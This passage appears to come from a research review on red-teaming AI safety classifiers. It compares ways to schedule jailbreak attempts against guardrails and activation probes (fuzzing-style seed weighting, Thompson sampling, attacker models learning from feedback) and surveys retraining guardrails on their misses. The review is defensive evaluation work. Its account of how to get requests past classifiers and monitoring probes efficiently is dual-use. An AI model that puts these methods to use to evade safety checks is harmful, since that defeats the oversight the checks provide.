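Böhme and colleagues' fuzzer, AFLFast, spreads its effort instead. It is based on AFL, a popular fuzzer that records the path each input takes through a program's code. When an input takes a new path, AFL keeps the input as a seed, even if the program doesn't crash.

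A toy program shows why keeping such inputs helps. It crashes only on the input "bad!" and checks the characters one at a time. Guessing all four characters at random would take about 4 billion tries. A fuzzer that changes one character at a time, and keeps any input that gets past one more check, has a 1 in 1,024 chance per try of passing the next check. Passing all four checks should take about 4,000 tries, but a fuzzer that makes a fixed 65,000 variants of every seed needs about 260,000.

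AFL wastes effort on real programs in a similar way. In a ten-minute run on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in program files, a tenth of the paths received between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs each, while 30% received just one. Many of the inputs on the crowded paths were simply invalid files that the program rejected. AFLFast sets the number of variants it makes from a seed by the formula

number of variants = base amount × 2ˢ / *f*, up to a fixed maximum,

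where *s* is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed and *f* is the number of inputs so far that took the same path. A new seed gets a short trial, and its allowance doubles each time it comes up again, but a crowded path reduces it. If two seeds have come up equally often, and one path has received 100 inputs and the other 4, the second seed gets 25 times as many variants.

In 24-hour runs on nm, AFLFast found six vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and another three that AFL didn't find in any of eight runs. A separate team ran both fuzzers on 150 programs from a US government hacking contest. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average and found seven that AFL missed, though in one run AFL found four that AFLFast missed.

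Better weights only make the search faster, because the two fuzzers alter inputs in the same way. Böhme and colleagues therefore expect AFL to find the same vulnerabilities if it runs for long enough.

Later schedulers have improved on AFLFast, but often only slightly:

- Yue, Wang and colleagues, in *EcoFuzz*, recast the allocation of effort as a bandit problem, in which a player has to learn which of several slot machines pays best by playing them.
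- *Effective Seed Scheduling for Fuzzing with Graph Centrality Analysis* (2022) ranks seeds by how much unexplored code they could lead to. It covered 4.21% more of the code's branches than AFLFast's schedule, averaged over 12 programs.
- The scheduler that Luo and colleagues built triggered 477 bugs over ten runs of each test, compared with 472 for AFLFast's schedule, which AFL's successor AFL++ now uses by default.

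Random choice is also hard to beat. In *PrescientFuzz* (2024), a scheduler based on AFLFast covered less code than one that picked seeds at random. *RandSet* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by choosing a small random subset of seeds each time that still covers everything the full collection covers. It covered 16.58% more code than AFL++ on one set of programs and 3.57% more on another. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), which has language-model agents investigate software, picks seeds that differ from one another. With a budget of $1,000, 99.0% of the scenarios it produced passed its approval check, compared with 90.2% for random choice and 83.2% for taking the newest seeds first. The higher rate indicates less overlap with scenarios already explored.

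This history supports spreading effort out more than it supports any particular formula. One difficulty in applying this idea to a safety classifier is that a neural network typically runs the same calculations on every prompt, so there are no code paths to count. Testers need a substitute, such as attack families or a measure of similarity between prompts, and the results will depend on how good the substitute is. In *Active Attacks*, retraining the target after each round has a similar effect without counting anything.

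The other difficulty is scale. AFL often makes 80,000 variants of one seed in about a minute, so its counts soon become informative. With only 200 tests, each of which may need a judge, most families would have a count of zero, one or two. But a fuzzer has to choose seeds quickly, because slow selection would use up the time that good seeds save. When each test is expensive, a tester can take the time to choose carefully.

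### Working only on what survives

The remaining rule has its history in research on image classifiers. An attacker changes an image too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it still gets right. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack as a standard test because many defences had looked strong only against weak attacks. AutoAttack combines four attacks that work in different ways and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Attacking a broken image again can't change the score, so later attacks need to run only on the unbroken images.

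On 49 defended models, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13. One model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. When the four attacks in AutoAttack were used separately, the model still classified 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% of images correctly. The third attack caused no errors, since the model's accuracy without any attack was also 79.3%. Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.5%, because some of them caused errors on images that the best single attack had not.

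Testers of a safety classifier can do the same with harmful requests instead of images. Suppose they have 1,000 requests and five techniques, each of which gets 20% of the remaining requests past the classifier. Running every technique on every request takes 5,000 tests, while running each one only on the requests that no earlier technique got through takes about 3,360. But the later techniques are then tested only on the harder requests, so their success rates can't be compared fairly with those of the earlier ones.

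This rule gives known misses no weight, so in the example pool the whole budget would go to the 980 blocked prompts. At a success rate of 0.5%, 200 variants would produce one success on average, on a prompt that nobody had broken before.

AutoAttack became the standard measure on RobustBench, a public leaderboard covering more than 120 defended models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked set of attacks with an automatically assembled one.

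Liu and colleagues' Adaptive Auto Attack also abandons the images that seem hardest to break. It attacks in rounds and ranks the remaining images by how close each is to being misclassified. It attacks every image in the first round, drops the hardest 10% in the second and 20% in the third, and continues until it is dropping 97%. Across nearly 50 models, it found a robust accuracy about 0.1 points lower than AutoAttack's while running the model roughly a tenth as many times.

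Dropping images gradually matters because early rankings are unreliable. In one of the paper's experiments, breakable images were only loosely separated from the rest after 100 steps of the attack, and became easy to pick out much later. A tester who dropped the bottom half at once would probably lose some images that more effort could break.

Abandoning the hardest cases makes sense when every case counts equally and the aim is to break as many as possible. But for a safety tester, the hardest requests to break could include the most dangerous ones, since developers have presumably worked hardest on those, and breaking one of them may matter more than breaking fifty others. Testers who adopt this rule should first exempt the requests they are not willing to give up on.

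### Choosing between known and untried options

Whichever rule the testers follow, they have to decide how long to stay with a seed or attack family that is working before they try another. Thompson sampling, a method for bandit problems, makes this choice by tracking how uncertain each option's success rate is.

1. For each option, count the successes *s* and failures *f* so far.
2. Draw a random number from the beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *f*. This distribution describes which success rates are plausible given the counts. It is flat between 0 and 1 for an untried option and narrows as results come in.
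3. Test the option with the highest draw.
4. Add the result to that option's counts and repeat.

Suppose that family A has succeeded in 10 of 100 tests and family B is untried. A's draws fall close to 0.11, while B's can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so B's draw is higher 89% of the time. If B keeps failing, that chance falls to 51% after 5 failures, 11% after 20 and 1% after 50. The testers therefore try B often at first and less often as it fails, without having to set a cut-off.

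A greedy rule, which always picks the option with the highest estimated rate, would drop B after eight failures in a row and return to it only if A's rate fell. Even if B's true success rate were 20%, twice A's observed rate, B would have a 17% chance of failing its first eight tries. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which Thompson sampling picks among three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, while the greedy rule would pick the same one every time.

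Thompson sampling dates from 1933, but researchers took little interest in it until around 2011, when experiments showed how well it worked. *Thompson Sampling for Unimodal Bandits* (2021) cites a later proof that, in the long run, it loses no more reward through wrong choices than any good method must. That proof assumes each option has a fixed success rate. In testing, the rate of new discoveries in a family falls as fewer remain to be found, and a budget of 200 tests is too small to rely on a long-run result.

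Thompson sampling also depends on how the testers define success. If every miss counts, it will settle on the known family that produces the most misses, much as Hedge does. If only a miss from a new family counts, the known family soon stops producing successes and the method shifts away from it.

Luo and colleagues expected a related problem in fuzzing, where plain Thompson sampling would probably keep choosing the same few seeds. They therefore multiply each draw by a second random number that tends to be small for code that many successful inputs have already reached. This correction increased the number of bugs their scheduler triggered only slightly, from 468 to 477.

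Another problem arises when there are more seeds than tests. With 1,000 untried seeds and a flat starting distribution, each seed begins with an estimated success rate of 50%, far higher than the rate against any real classifier. An untried seed would nearly always have the highest draw, so almost all of the 200 tests would go to untried seeds, and the result would be close to even testing.

Testers can avoid this by choosing among perhaps 20 families rather than individual seeds, or by starting from realistic rates. In the example, parameters of 1 and 9 would give each missed seed a starting estimate of 10%, and parameters of 1 and 199 would give each blocked seed 0.5%. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) does both, choosing among 30 fixed attacks and setting their starting estimates from past success rates.

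## Does adaptive testing find more jailbreaks than uniform testing at the same cost?

Adaptive testing usually produces more successful attacks than uniform testing with the same number of tests. The evidence that it finds more kinds of jailbreak is less clear, because most studies count only successes. No published study appears to compare uniform and weighted sampling from a prompt pool when testing a deployed safety classifier. The closest evidence comes from studies of schedulers that reorder known attacks, attacker models that learn from feedback, and a method that retrains its target.

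A comparison means little unless both sides get the same budget. *MT-JailBench* (2026) limited each of several conversational attack methods to ten exchanges with no restarts, and three that relied on backtracking or changing strategy succeeded much less often. Which method does better can also depend on the size of the budget. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that a feedback-driven search beat independent resampling by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls per request, but lost by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100 calls.

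### Choosing the next attack from a fixed list

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* adapts only the order of attacks. Its researchers took 30 known attacks and 100 harmful requests and allowed five attempts per request, stopping as soon as one succeeded. A good order therefore breaks more requests within the limit. They compared four ways of choosing it:

- A static ranking orders the attacks by their past success rates on 50 other requests and never changes.
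- Thompson sampling starts from the same rates and updates them after each request.
- A model-guided ranking has GPT-4o order the attacks for each request, using the past rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target.
- A model-guided ranking with feedback also moves attacks up or down according to their results on earlier requests.

The researchers attacked three language models without a defence, then one of them, GPT-5.2, behind three defences. Backtranslation infers from the model's reply what the user was really asking for, SmoothLLM tries slightly altered copies of the prompt, and Llama Guard is a safety classifier. Each cell below gives the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded on the first attempt, then within five attempts.

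| Target and defence | Static ranking | Thompson sampling | Model-guided | Model-guided with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none | 92 / 99 | 86 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B, none | 59 / 90 | 50 / 87 | 59 / 90 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2, none | 36 / 77 | 43 / 78 | 39 / 79 | 44 / 80 |
| GPT-5.2, Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 25 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2, SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 26 / 55 | 27 / 54 | 28 / 55 |
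| GPT-5.2, Llama Guard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 25 | 5 / 28 | 14 / 35 |

Feedback made little difference where the old ranking was still accurate. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attacks tried in the static ranking's order already broke 99% of requests within five attempts. On Gemma-4-26B, Thompson sampling did worse than the static ranking, presumably because it used attempts on attacks that were correctly ranked low.

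At five attempts, feedback helped most with Llama Guard, where the static ranking was most out of date. That ranking used past success rates from tests without a defence, and a classifier like Llama Guard stops some attacks far more often than others. The attack ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the best. Trying attacks in the static order succeeded on 19% of requests within three attempts, and the fourth and fifth attempts added no further successes.

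Thompson sampling can correct an outdated ranking because it gives past success rates little weight. It treats each rate as if it came from five tests, then adds one success and one failure. An attack with a past rate of 90% therefore starts with an estimate of 79%, and one with a past rate of 40% starts at 43%. If a new classifier blocks the first attack completely, six failures bring its estimate below 43%, and the sampler will then usually try the other attack before it. A static ranking would waste an attempt on the blocked attack for every request that reached it. If the past rates still hold, the sampler wastes a few attempts by occasionally trying a weaker attack before a stronger one.

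The gains from Thompson sampling are also uncertain. With Llama Guard, it beat the static ranking by an average of 6.4 percentage points at five attempts, but its results varied by 7 points depending on the order of the requests. With SmoothLLM, the gain was 3.8 points and the results varied by 8. A team that ran Thompson sampling once could see a much smaller or larger gain than the average.

The model-guided ranking with feedback was steadier. With Llama Guard it varied by only 1 point, while feedback added 6.6 points to the same ranking. The paper attributes the steadiness to GPT-4o's guidance, but the formula also limits how far feedback can move an attack. The top attack starts with a score of 30, the next with 29, and so on down to 1. Feedback then adds the logarithm of (1 + successes) / (1 + failures) to each score. An attack that fails 19 times and never succeeds therefore loses about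 3 from its score, or three places in a list of 30.

These comparisons held the number of attempts equal, but not the total cost. With Llama Guard, the model-guided ranking with feedback used about 10,700 tokens per request on attacks and another 11,800 on choosing their order, while Thompson sampling used 11,600 in all. Caching lowers the price of most of the ordering tokens, but a tester who pays by the token might still do better to run Thompson sampling with more attempts. The study didn't include that comparison.

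The static ranking also differs from uniform testing because it favours attacks that worked before. Removing its past success rates leaves a random order, which is the closest available baseline to uniform testing. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, the random order broke 19% of requests within five attempts, while Thompson sampling, also without past success rates, broke 64%. The corresponding figures were 74% and 80% for Gemma-4-26B, and 83% and 96% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

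The 45-point gap on GPT-5.2 may be partly due to an unlucky random order. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the random order broke 15% of requests on the first attempt and 72% within three. If every request had its own random order, the second and third attacks would be no better on average than the first, so three attempts could break at most about 45%. The researchers therefore seem to have used one shuffled order for all requests. If that order began with five weak attacks, almost any other method would look good in comparison. They also ran this comparison only without a defence, so it doesn't show how much Thompson sampling gains over a random order against a safety classifier.

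On undefended GPT-5.2, past results helped more than feedback. The static ranking, which relied on past results, broke 77% of requests, while Thompson sampling without past rates broke 64%. But this comparison leaves out the attempts needed to collect those results. Trying 30 attacks once on each of 50 requests takes 1,500 attempts, three times the 500 that a scheduler could use on the 100 test requests. Using past results therefore makes sense for testers who already have them, but others may need fewer attempts overall if they learn as they go.

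### Learning from failed attempts

Feedback can also change the attacks themselves, if an attacker model reads its earlier attempts and writes new ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that this kind of adaptation did worse than starting afresh each time. Their team at Google DeepMind builds probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

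To test such defences, an attacker model rewrote 100 harmful requests, with 20 separate runs per request and up to ten turns per run. After each turn, the attacker received its earlier attempts and whether each had got past the monitoring classifier and drawn a harmful reply. A reply counted as harmful only if it was at least as harmful as the reply a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. This kept the attacker from succeeding by rewriting a request into something harmless.

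The researchers used the first turn of each run, when the attacker had no history, to estimate how well independent attempts would have done. They took the share of a request's 20 runs that succeeded on the first turn as its success rate, then calculated the chance of at least one success in a given number of independent attempts. If 4 of the 20 runs succeeded on the first turn, the estimated chance is 20% for one attempt and 89% for ten. Summed over the 100 requests, the estimate for independent attempts was higher than the observed result for the attacker with a memory at every run length above one turn.

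The team calculated this baseline instead of running it, and the calculation probably understates how many requests independent attempts would break. A request with a true success rate of 2% has a 67% chance of showing no successes in 20 runs. The formula then predicts that the request will never break, although ten real attempts would have an 18% chance of breaking it. Requests that show too many successes by luck only partly offset these errors. The predicted chance of a break rises more slowly at higher success rates, so an overestimate adds less to the total than an equal underestimate takes away.

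Two changes did help. An automatic search for better attacker instructions raised the attacker's single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%, though independent attempts with the new instructions still did better than attempts with a memory. When the attacker also saw a few successful and failed attacks from other runs, it did better than independent attempts, but by a negligible margin.

The result is evidence against one kind of adaptation, in which an attacker model reads its own history on a single request. The search for better instructions was also adaptive, and it worked, but the comparison leaves out the effort it took. The experiment didn't test reweighting, because every request had the same allowance. Testers can still reweight independent attempts, for example by dropping each request once an attempt succeeds, as AutoAttack does with images.

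In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that, with the same number of calls to the target, an attacker model succeeded more often when its attempts built on one another than when they were independent. The gap grew with the number of calls. The target was a GPT-5-series model, and the attacker tried to make it disobey its higher-priority instructions.

Differences in feedback might explain the conflict with Google's result. OpenAI's attacker could see the target's full response, its word probabilities, and assessments from judge models. Google's attacker mainly learned whether each attempt had succeeded. The tasks and models also differed, so neither result establishes how well an attacker would do against a safety classifier. But Google's result is probably the better guide for a classifier that returns only "blocked" or "passed", because an attacker can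 learn little from that feedback.

### Feedback between rounds

Feedback appears to have helped a great deal in another study of a probe. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) attacked a probe that flags high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to serious harm or large benefits. The probe makes the same two kinds of error as a safety classifier, although it isn't one.

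In each run, an attacker model wrote five conversations per round for 20 rounds. After each round, it received feedback on which conversations had fooled the probe, with a short explanation from a judge model. The researchers ran the experiment separately for misses and false alarms, with four attacker models. The table gives the share of conversations that fooled the probe.

| Attacker | Misses, first round | Misses, last ten rounds | False alarms, first round | False alarms, last ten rounds |
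|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 20.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The study had no control in which an attacker wrote 100 conversations without feedback, but the first round allows a rough estimate. At GPT-5's first-round rate of 8%, 100 independent conversations would contain about 8 misses. With feedback, GPT-5 produced about 49 per 100. The first-round rate is uncertain because most figures come from about five runs, and 8% of 25 conversations is only two. But even if the true rate were 25%, near the highest rate plausible given two misses in 25, feedback would have nearly doubled the number of misses.

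Unlike some other attackers, GPT-OSS-120B was no better at finding misses in the later rounds. A third of its batches were unusable, mostly because they didn't follow the required format. The success rates exclude those batches, although a tester would still have to pay for them.

Results also varied widely between runs with the same attacker. Gemma-3-27B achieved a miss rate of 78% in one run and found no misses in two others. Attackers tended to settle on a strategy within the first three rounds, whether or not it was a good one, and Blandfort and Graham recommend several runs over one very long run. Settling early could explain why independent attempts did so well in the Gemini study, since each attempt is a chance to start with a better strategy.

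The judge was a chat version of GPT-5, and the researchers disagreed with some of its labels. For example, it labeled a conversation about trouble updating the mailing address on an investment account as high-stakes. If the probe called that conversation low-stakes, the study would count this as a miss, and the feedback would encourage the attacker to write more conversations like it. Some of the improvement between rounds could therefore come from the attacker learning the judge's mistakes as well as the probe's.

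### Retraining the target

*Active Attacks* retrains the target after each round and returns the attacker to its starting state so that it doesn't keep repeating earlier attacks. The baseline attacker is trained the same way, but against a target that never changes. Both attackers got the same number of scored attempts. Against the smallest target, training the attacker took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and retraining the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes, about 6%.

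The paper's main result, a rise in cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, is a comparison between two attackers. The researchers collected 1,024 prompts from each attacker and used each set to repair a separate copy of the target. They then attacked each copy with the other attacker's prompts. The adaptive attacker's prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the baseline's prompts, and the baseline's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the other copy.

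Cross-attack success comes closer to measuring remaining jailbreaks than the other studies' success rates, because it shows how often one attacker's prompts work after a repair based on another attacker's prompts. The 31.28% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 26 points, so it is imprecise. But the pattern held for the other three targets. The adaptive attacker's prompts succeeded against repaired copies between 24% and 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the baseline's prompts.

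All of these figures depend on one small classifier, the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2. Its outputs were used to reward the attackers during training, to determine which attacks succeeded in the final tests, and to sort the prompts into categories. An attacker that learned to trigger the classifier's false positives would therefore look better by every measure. This may have happened to some extent, since one of the paper's examples of a successful attack is a question about treating tetanus, which the target answered with ordinary medical information.

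The researchers repeated part of the experiment with a second classifier, HarmAug-Guard. The adaptive attacker succeeded 87.35% of the time, compared with 82.03% for the baseline, and its prompts were slightly more varied. But they ran this check on the original target, not the repaired copies, so it doesn't confirm the cross-attack result. The paper also reports an identical success rate and standard deviation for the adaptive attacker under Llama Guard 2, which could be a copying error.

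The targets were language models with at most seven billion parameters and no separate safety classifier. To use the method on a safety classifier, testers would need a copy they could retrain. A developer would have one, but an outside tester of a commercial system usually wouldn't.

### Successes or kinds of failure

Blandfort and Graham counted every conversation that fooled the probe, whereas Kramár's team counted a request as broken after one success and ignored any further successes. That difference alone could make feedback look valuable in one study and useless in the other.

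Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of success on each attempt until one works, and then copies that attempt with a 90% success rate. Over ten attempts it will average about 5.9 successes, compared with 2 for independent attempts at 20%. But the chance of succeeding at least once is 89% in both cases. The extra successes come from copying the first one, so they don't reveal anything that independent attempts would have missed.

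The copying in the probe study may have been of this sort. GPT-5 wrote in a summary after one of its runs that the successful conversations were mostly about routine administration, such as university records, payroll and staff paperwork, in neutral language that played down the consequences. Dozens of misses could therefore come from a single weakness. Blandfort and Graham had asked for diverse conversations, but the probe can miss two conversations on different subjects for the same reason.

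They also ran tests in which every conversation had to fit one of five settings, such as medical or financial. GPT-5 still produced misses in all five, at rates from 40% to 89% against a second probe, though most of these rates come from single runs. Testing each setting separately guarantees a spread of subjects, but it would reveal different weaknesses only if the probe failed for different reasons in different settings.

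The scheduling study counted broken requests, as Kramár's team did. One attack that broke 50 requests would score the same as ten attacks that broke five each, although developers would have one weakness to repair in the first case and perhaps ten in the second. GPT-4o was instructed to put dissimilar attacks near the top of its ranking, which might have made the successes more varied, but the score doesn't measure variety.

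*Active Attacks* gives the clearest evidence that counting successes can favour the wrong method. Before any repairs, the baseline's prompts succeeded 97% of the time on average across the four targets, compared with 89% for the adaptive attacker's. But after targets were trained on each set of prompts, the adaptive attacker's prompts were far better than the baseline's at finding weaknesses that training on the other set had left unrepaired.

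The prompts suggest why. All six of the paper's baseline examples against its smallest target are ways of finding out where someone lives, while the adaptive attacker's examples cover six of the classifier's 11 hazard categories. One of those six categories is represented by the tetanus question, so the real number may be five. The categories are subjects, not attack families, and a plain question about a new subject can expose a gap in a model's training without using a new disguise.

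Testers can build variety into the search itself. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a method closer to weighted draws from a prompt pool than the methods in any of the later studies. The method first tests a random sample from a large pool, then fits a statistical model that predicts how offensive a reply each untested prompt will produce, based on the results for similar prompts. It then picks the prompts that best combine a high predicted score and wording that overlaps little with the failures already found.

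One test used a pool of a million machine-written prompts and a budget of 20,000 queries, enough to try 2% of the pool. The adaptive method found more than three times as many failures as the methods it was compared with, and the failures were more varied. This version of the method also replaced words in the prompts it chose, so part of the gain may come from better editing rather than better selection.

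The target was BlenderBot-3B, a small chatbot now several years out of date, and a failure was any reply that another classifier labeled offensive. The chatbot was probably much easier to break than a current model behind a safety classifier. The measure of variety is also limited because it compares only wording. Even with a measure based on meaning, *Active Attacks* found that prompts could score as diverse when nearly all of them belonged to one category.

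## Does training on the misses leave fewer jailbreaks?

Training a classifier on the jailbreaks it missed usually fixes its failures on those kinds of jailbreak, but often helps much less with other kinds. Training on the misses alone tends to work worse than mixing them with prompts the classifier already gets right. The most direct evidence comes from one commercial guardrail, and the rest comes mainly from an experimental guard model and two related problems, training language models to refuse and training probes.

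In a round of repair, testers first collect misses and check their labels. Developers turn the misses into training data and retrain the classifier, and the testers test it again. The second test must use prompts from outside the training data and count false alarms as well as misses.

### Training only on the hard records

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* compares several ways of choosing the training data. The Chinese company Sangfor uses a system called SESG to retrain its guardrail whenever staff confirm that a new kind of threat is getting past it. Starting from at least 30 examples of the threat, language models write about 4,000 training records, half of them harmful and half harmless. Another step checks each label against rules written for that threat and sends back the records that fail.

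The current guardrail then judges every record eight times, with random sampling turned on. A record is "hard" if the guardrail gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence in its verdicts is 0.8 or less. All other records are "easy". Eight passes catch many errors that a single pass would miss. If the guardrail gets a record wrong one time in ten, it has a 57% chance of making at least one error in eight passes.

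SESG keeps all the hard records and a random sample of the easy ones. It keeps one easy record for every two hard ones for the label that the guardrail handles better, and one for every four for the other label.

Sangfor's team tested this mix on two threats. The first was content that promotes or coaches gambling, most of which the original guardrail let through. The second was role-play requests, where the guardrail caught nearly all the harmful ones but also blocked two-thirds of the harmless ones. The team compared training on SESG's mix with training on all 4,000 records, the hard records alone, and a mix with the two sampling rates swapped.

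The table gives each result as an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 100 × 2 × (harmful records caught) / (2 × (harmful records caught) + misses + false alarms)

The error counts are calculated from the published rates and the sizes of the test sets. The gambling test set had 357 harmful and 399 harmless records, and the role-play test set had 1,260 harmful and 643 harmless records.

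| Threat and training data | New training records | Misses | False alarms | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, original guardrail | none | 205 | 71 | 52.42 |
| Gambling, hard records only | 2,080 | 36 | 35 | 90.06 |
| Gambling, swapped rates | 2,980 | 12 | 32 | 94.00 |
| Gambling, all records | 4,000 | 11 | 8 | 97.32 |
| Gambling, SESG's mix | 2,740 | 4 | 6 | 98.61 |
| Role-play, original guardrail | none | 33 | 430 | 84.12 |
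| Role-play, hard records only | 1,674 | 134 | 20 | 89.37 |
| Role-play, swapped rates | 2,368 | 59 | 9 | 97.26 |
| Role-play, all records | 4,000 | 30 | 9 | 98.46 |
| Role-play, SESG's mix | 2,235 | 29 | 11 | 98.44 |

The F1 of 89.37 for role-play with hard records only is probably a copying error. It is identical to the percentage of harmful records caught in that test, and the F1 calculated from the error counts is about 93.6. At 93.6, hard records alone still did worse than any other training set, but the gap to the full batch is about 5 points instead of 9.

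For role-play, training on the hard records alone fixed most of the false alarms but raised misses from 33 to 134. The sampling rule and the record totals imply that about 1,100 of the 1,674 hard records were harmless. The training data therefore biased the new guardrail towards passing role-play requests, with few examples to counter the bias. SESG's mix added about 285 easy harmful records and left 29 misses, while the swapped rates added half as many and left 59.

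Sangfor's new guardrail replaces the old one, so it has to classify the easy prompts correctly by itself, whereas in boosting the earlier classifiers would still vote on them.

Wrong labels probably don't explain the poor results, since the records had already passed the label check. The amount of data could explain part of the loss, because the hard-only sets were about half the size of the full batch and the team didn't test a random sample of the same size. But it can't easily explain all of it, because SESG's mix had fewer records than the swapped rates and still beat them on both threats.

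Compared with the full batch, SESG's mix reduced the amount of new training data more clearly than it improved accuracy. The model trained on the mix made 10 errors instead of 19 on gambling and 40 instead of 39 on role-play, differences small enough to be chance. But the mix used 32% fewer new records for gambling and 44% fewer for role-play. This reduction matters to Sangfor because every round trains a fresh model on everything kept from earlier rounds.

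### What a repair does for other threats

Sangfor's six rounds of repair also show how much repairing the guardrail against one threat helps with the next. The team tested every version of the guardrail on all six threats, including those that version had not yet been trained on. The table gives the F1 score on each threat for the original version, the last version before the repair for that threat, and the version just after that repair.

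| Threat, in order of repair | Original version | Just before its own repair | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 |
| False claims about territory | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 |
| Promotion of gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 |

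Repairing the guardrail against other threats raised its score on a given threat by 3 to 11 points in total, even after five rounds, while repairing it against that threat raised the score by 11 to 74 points. If a developer had fixed the first five threats, the guardrail would still have done poorly on the sixth.

The repairs carried over to new attacks of the same kind, so the guardrail had learned more than the wording of its training examples. For each of the three disguises, the team built a separate test set from a published attack that was not used in training. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so the share caught can be calculated from the F1 scores. Repair raised that share from 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 80% to 96% for role-play, and from 63% to 86% for mathematical notation. Between 4% and 14% of the attacks still got through, depending on the disguise.

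The original guardrail's errors showed where it was weak, but most of the training data was newly written. SESG turned a few dozen examples of each threat into thousands. Developers who retrained on 20 missed prompts without generating more like them might see less improvement on new attacks.

### Giving larger errors a larger penalty

SESG sometimes runs a second training stage whose weights are closer to boosting's. This stage runs if the retrained guardrail scores between 90 and 95 on the new threat, or if its score on an earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points. The guardrail answers each prompt eight times. Reinforcement learning then penalises wrong answers, with a heavier penalty for misses than for false alarms. The penalty on each prompt also increases with the share of the eight answers that were wrong.

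Two of the six rounds needed this stage. It raised the score on classical Chinese from 92.65 to 96.65, and on role-play from 93.46 to 98.44. In the role-play round, the scores on the four threats already repaired also rose by 1 to 3 points each. But the score on mathematical notation, which the guardrail had not yet trained on, fell from 73.19 to 68.67.

That fall suggests that extra training on known errors can make a classifier worse at handling an unfamiliar attack, but it is only one result. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the team tested the guardrail with and without the whole stage. Both the gains and the loss could come from the additional training rather than from its emphasis on errors.

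### Deriving weights from the worst case

Zhang and colleagues better isolate the effect of weighting, although they train language models to refuse harmful requests rather than training a classifier. Their method, WARDEN, changes only how training combines the losses on different examples.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, with every example counting equally. WARDEN minimises the highest weighted average that an imagined opponent could produce by shifting weight towards the examples with the largest losses. Without a limit, the opponent would put all the weight on the single worst example. The method therefore measures how far the weights have moved from equal:

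*D* = *q*₁ ln(*nq*₁) + *q*₂ ln(*nq*₂) + … + *q*ₙ ln(*nq*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of examples and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are their weights. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. The opponent must keep *D* at or below a limit ε, and each unit of *D* incurs a penalty of κ.

The weights follow in three steps:

1. Replace the limit with an extra price λ per unit of *D*, set just high enough to keep the opponent within the limit. If *L*ᵢ is the loss on example *i*, the opponent now maximises the sum of *q*ᵢ*L*ᵢ minus (λ + κ)*D*.
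2. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one example to another can't raise the total. The derivative, *L*ᵢ − (λ + κ)(ln(*nq*ᵢ) + 1), must therefore be the same for every example.
3. Setting the derivatives for examples *i* and *j* equal gives *L*ᵢ − *L*ⱼ = (λ + κ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*q*ⱼ). Each weight must therefore be proportional to exp(*L*ᵢ/(λ + κ)).

The weights are nearly equal when λ + κ is large, but a few high-loss examples get most of the weight when it is small. κ is always positive, which prevents division by zero when the limit isn't needed and λ falls to zero.

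WARDEN calculates its weights for each small batch of training examples from the current losses alone, whereas Hedge's weights depend on the results of every earlier round. In WARDEN, an example therefore loses its extra weight as soon as the model has learned it.

The limit can make WARDEN shift much less weight to the misses than AdaBoost does. In the pool of 1,000 harmful prompts with 20 misses, we can assume for simplicity that all the misses have the same loss and all the blocked prompts share a lower one. With ε = 0.1, which worked best in the experiment that varied the limit, the misses' share of the weight could then rise from 2% to at most about 11%, and each miss would count six times as much as a blocked prompt. AdaBoost's first update gives the misses half the weight, so each counts 49 times as much. WARDEN would need an ε of about 1.27 to allow that.

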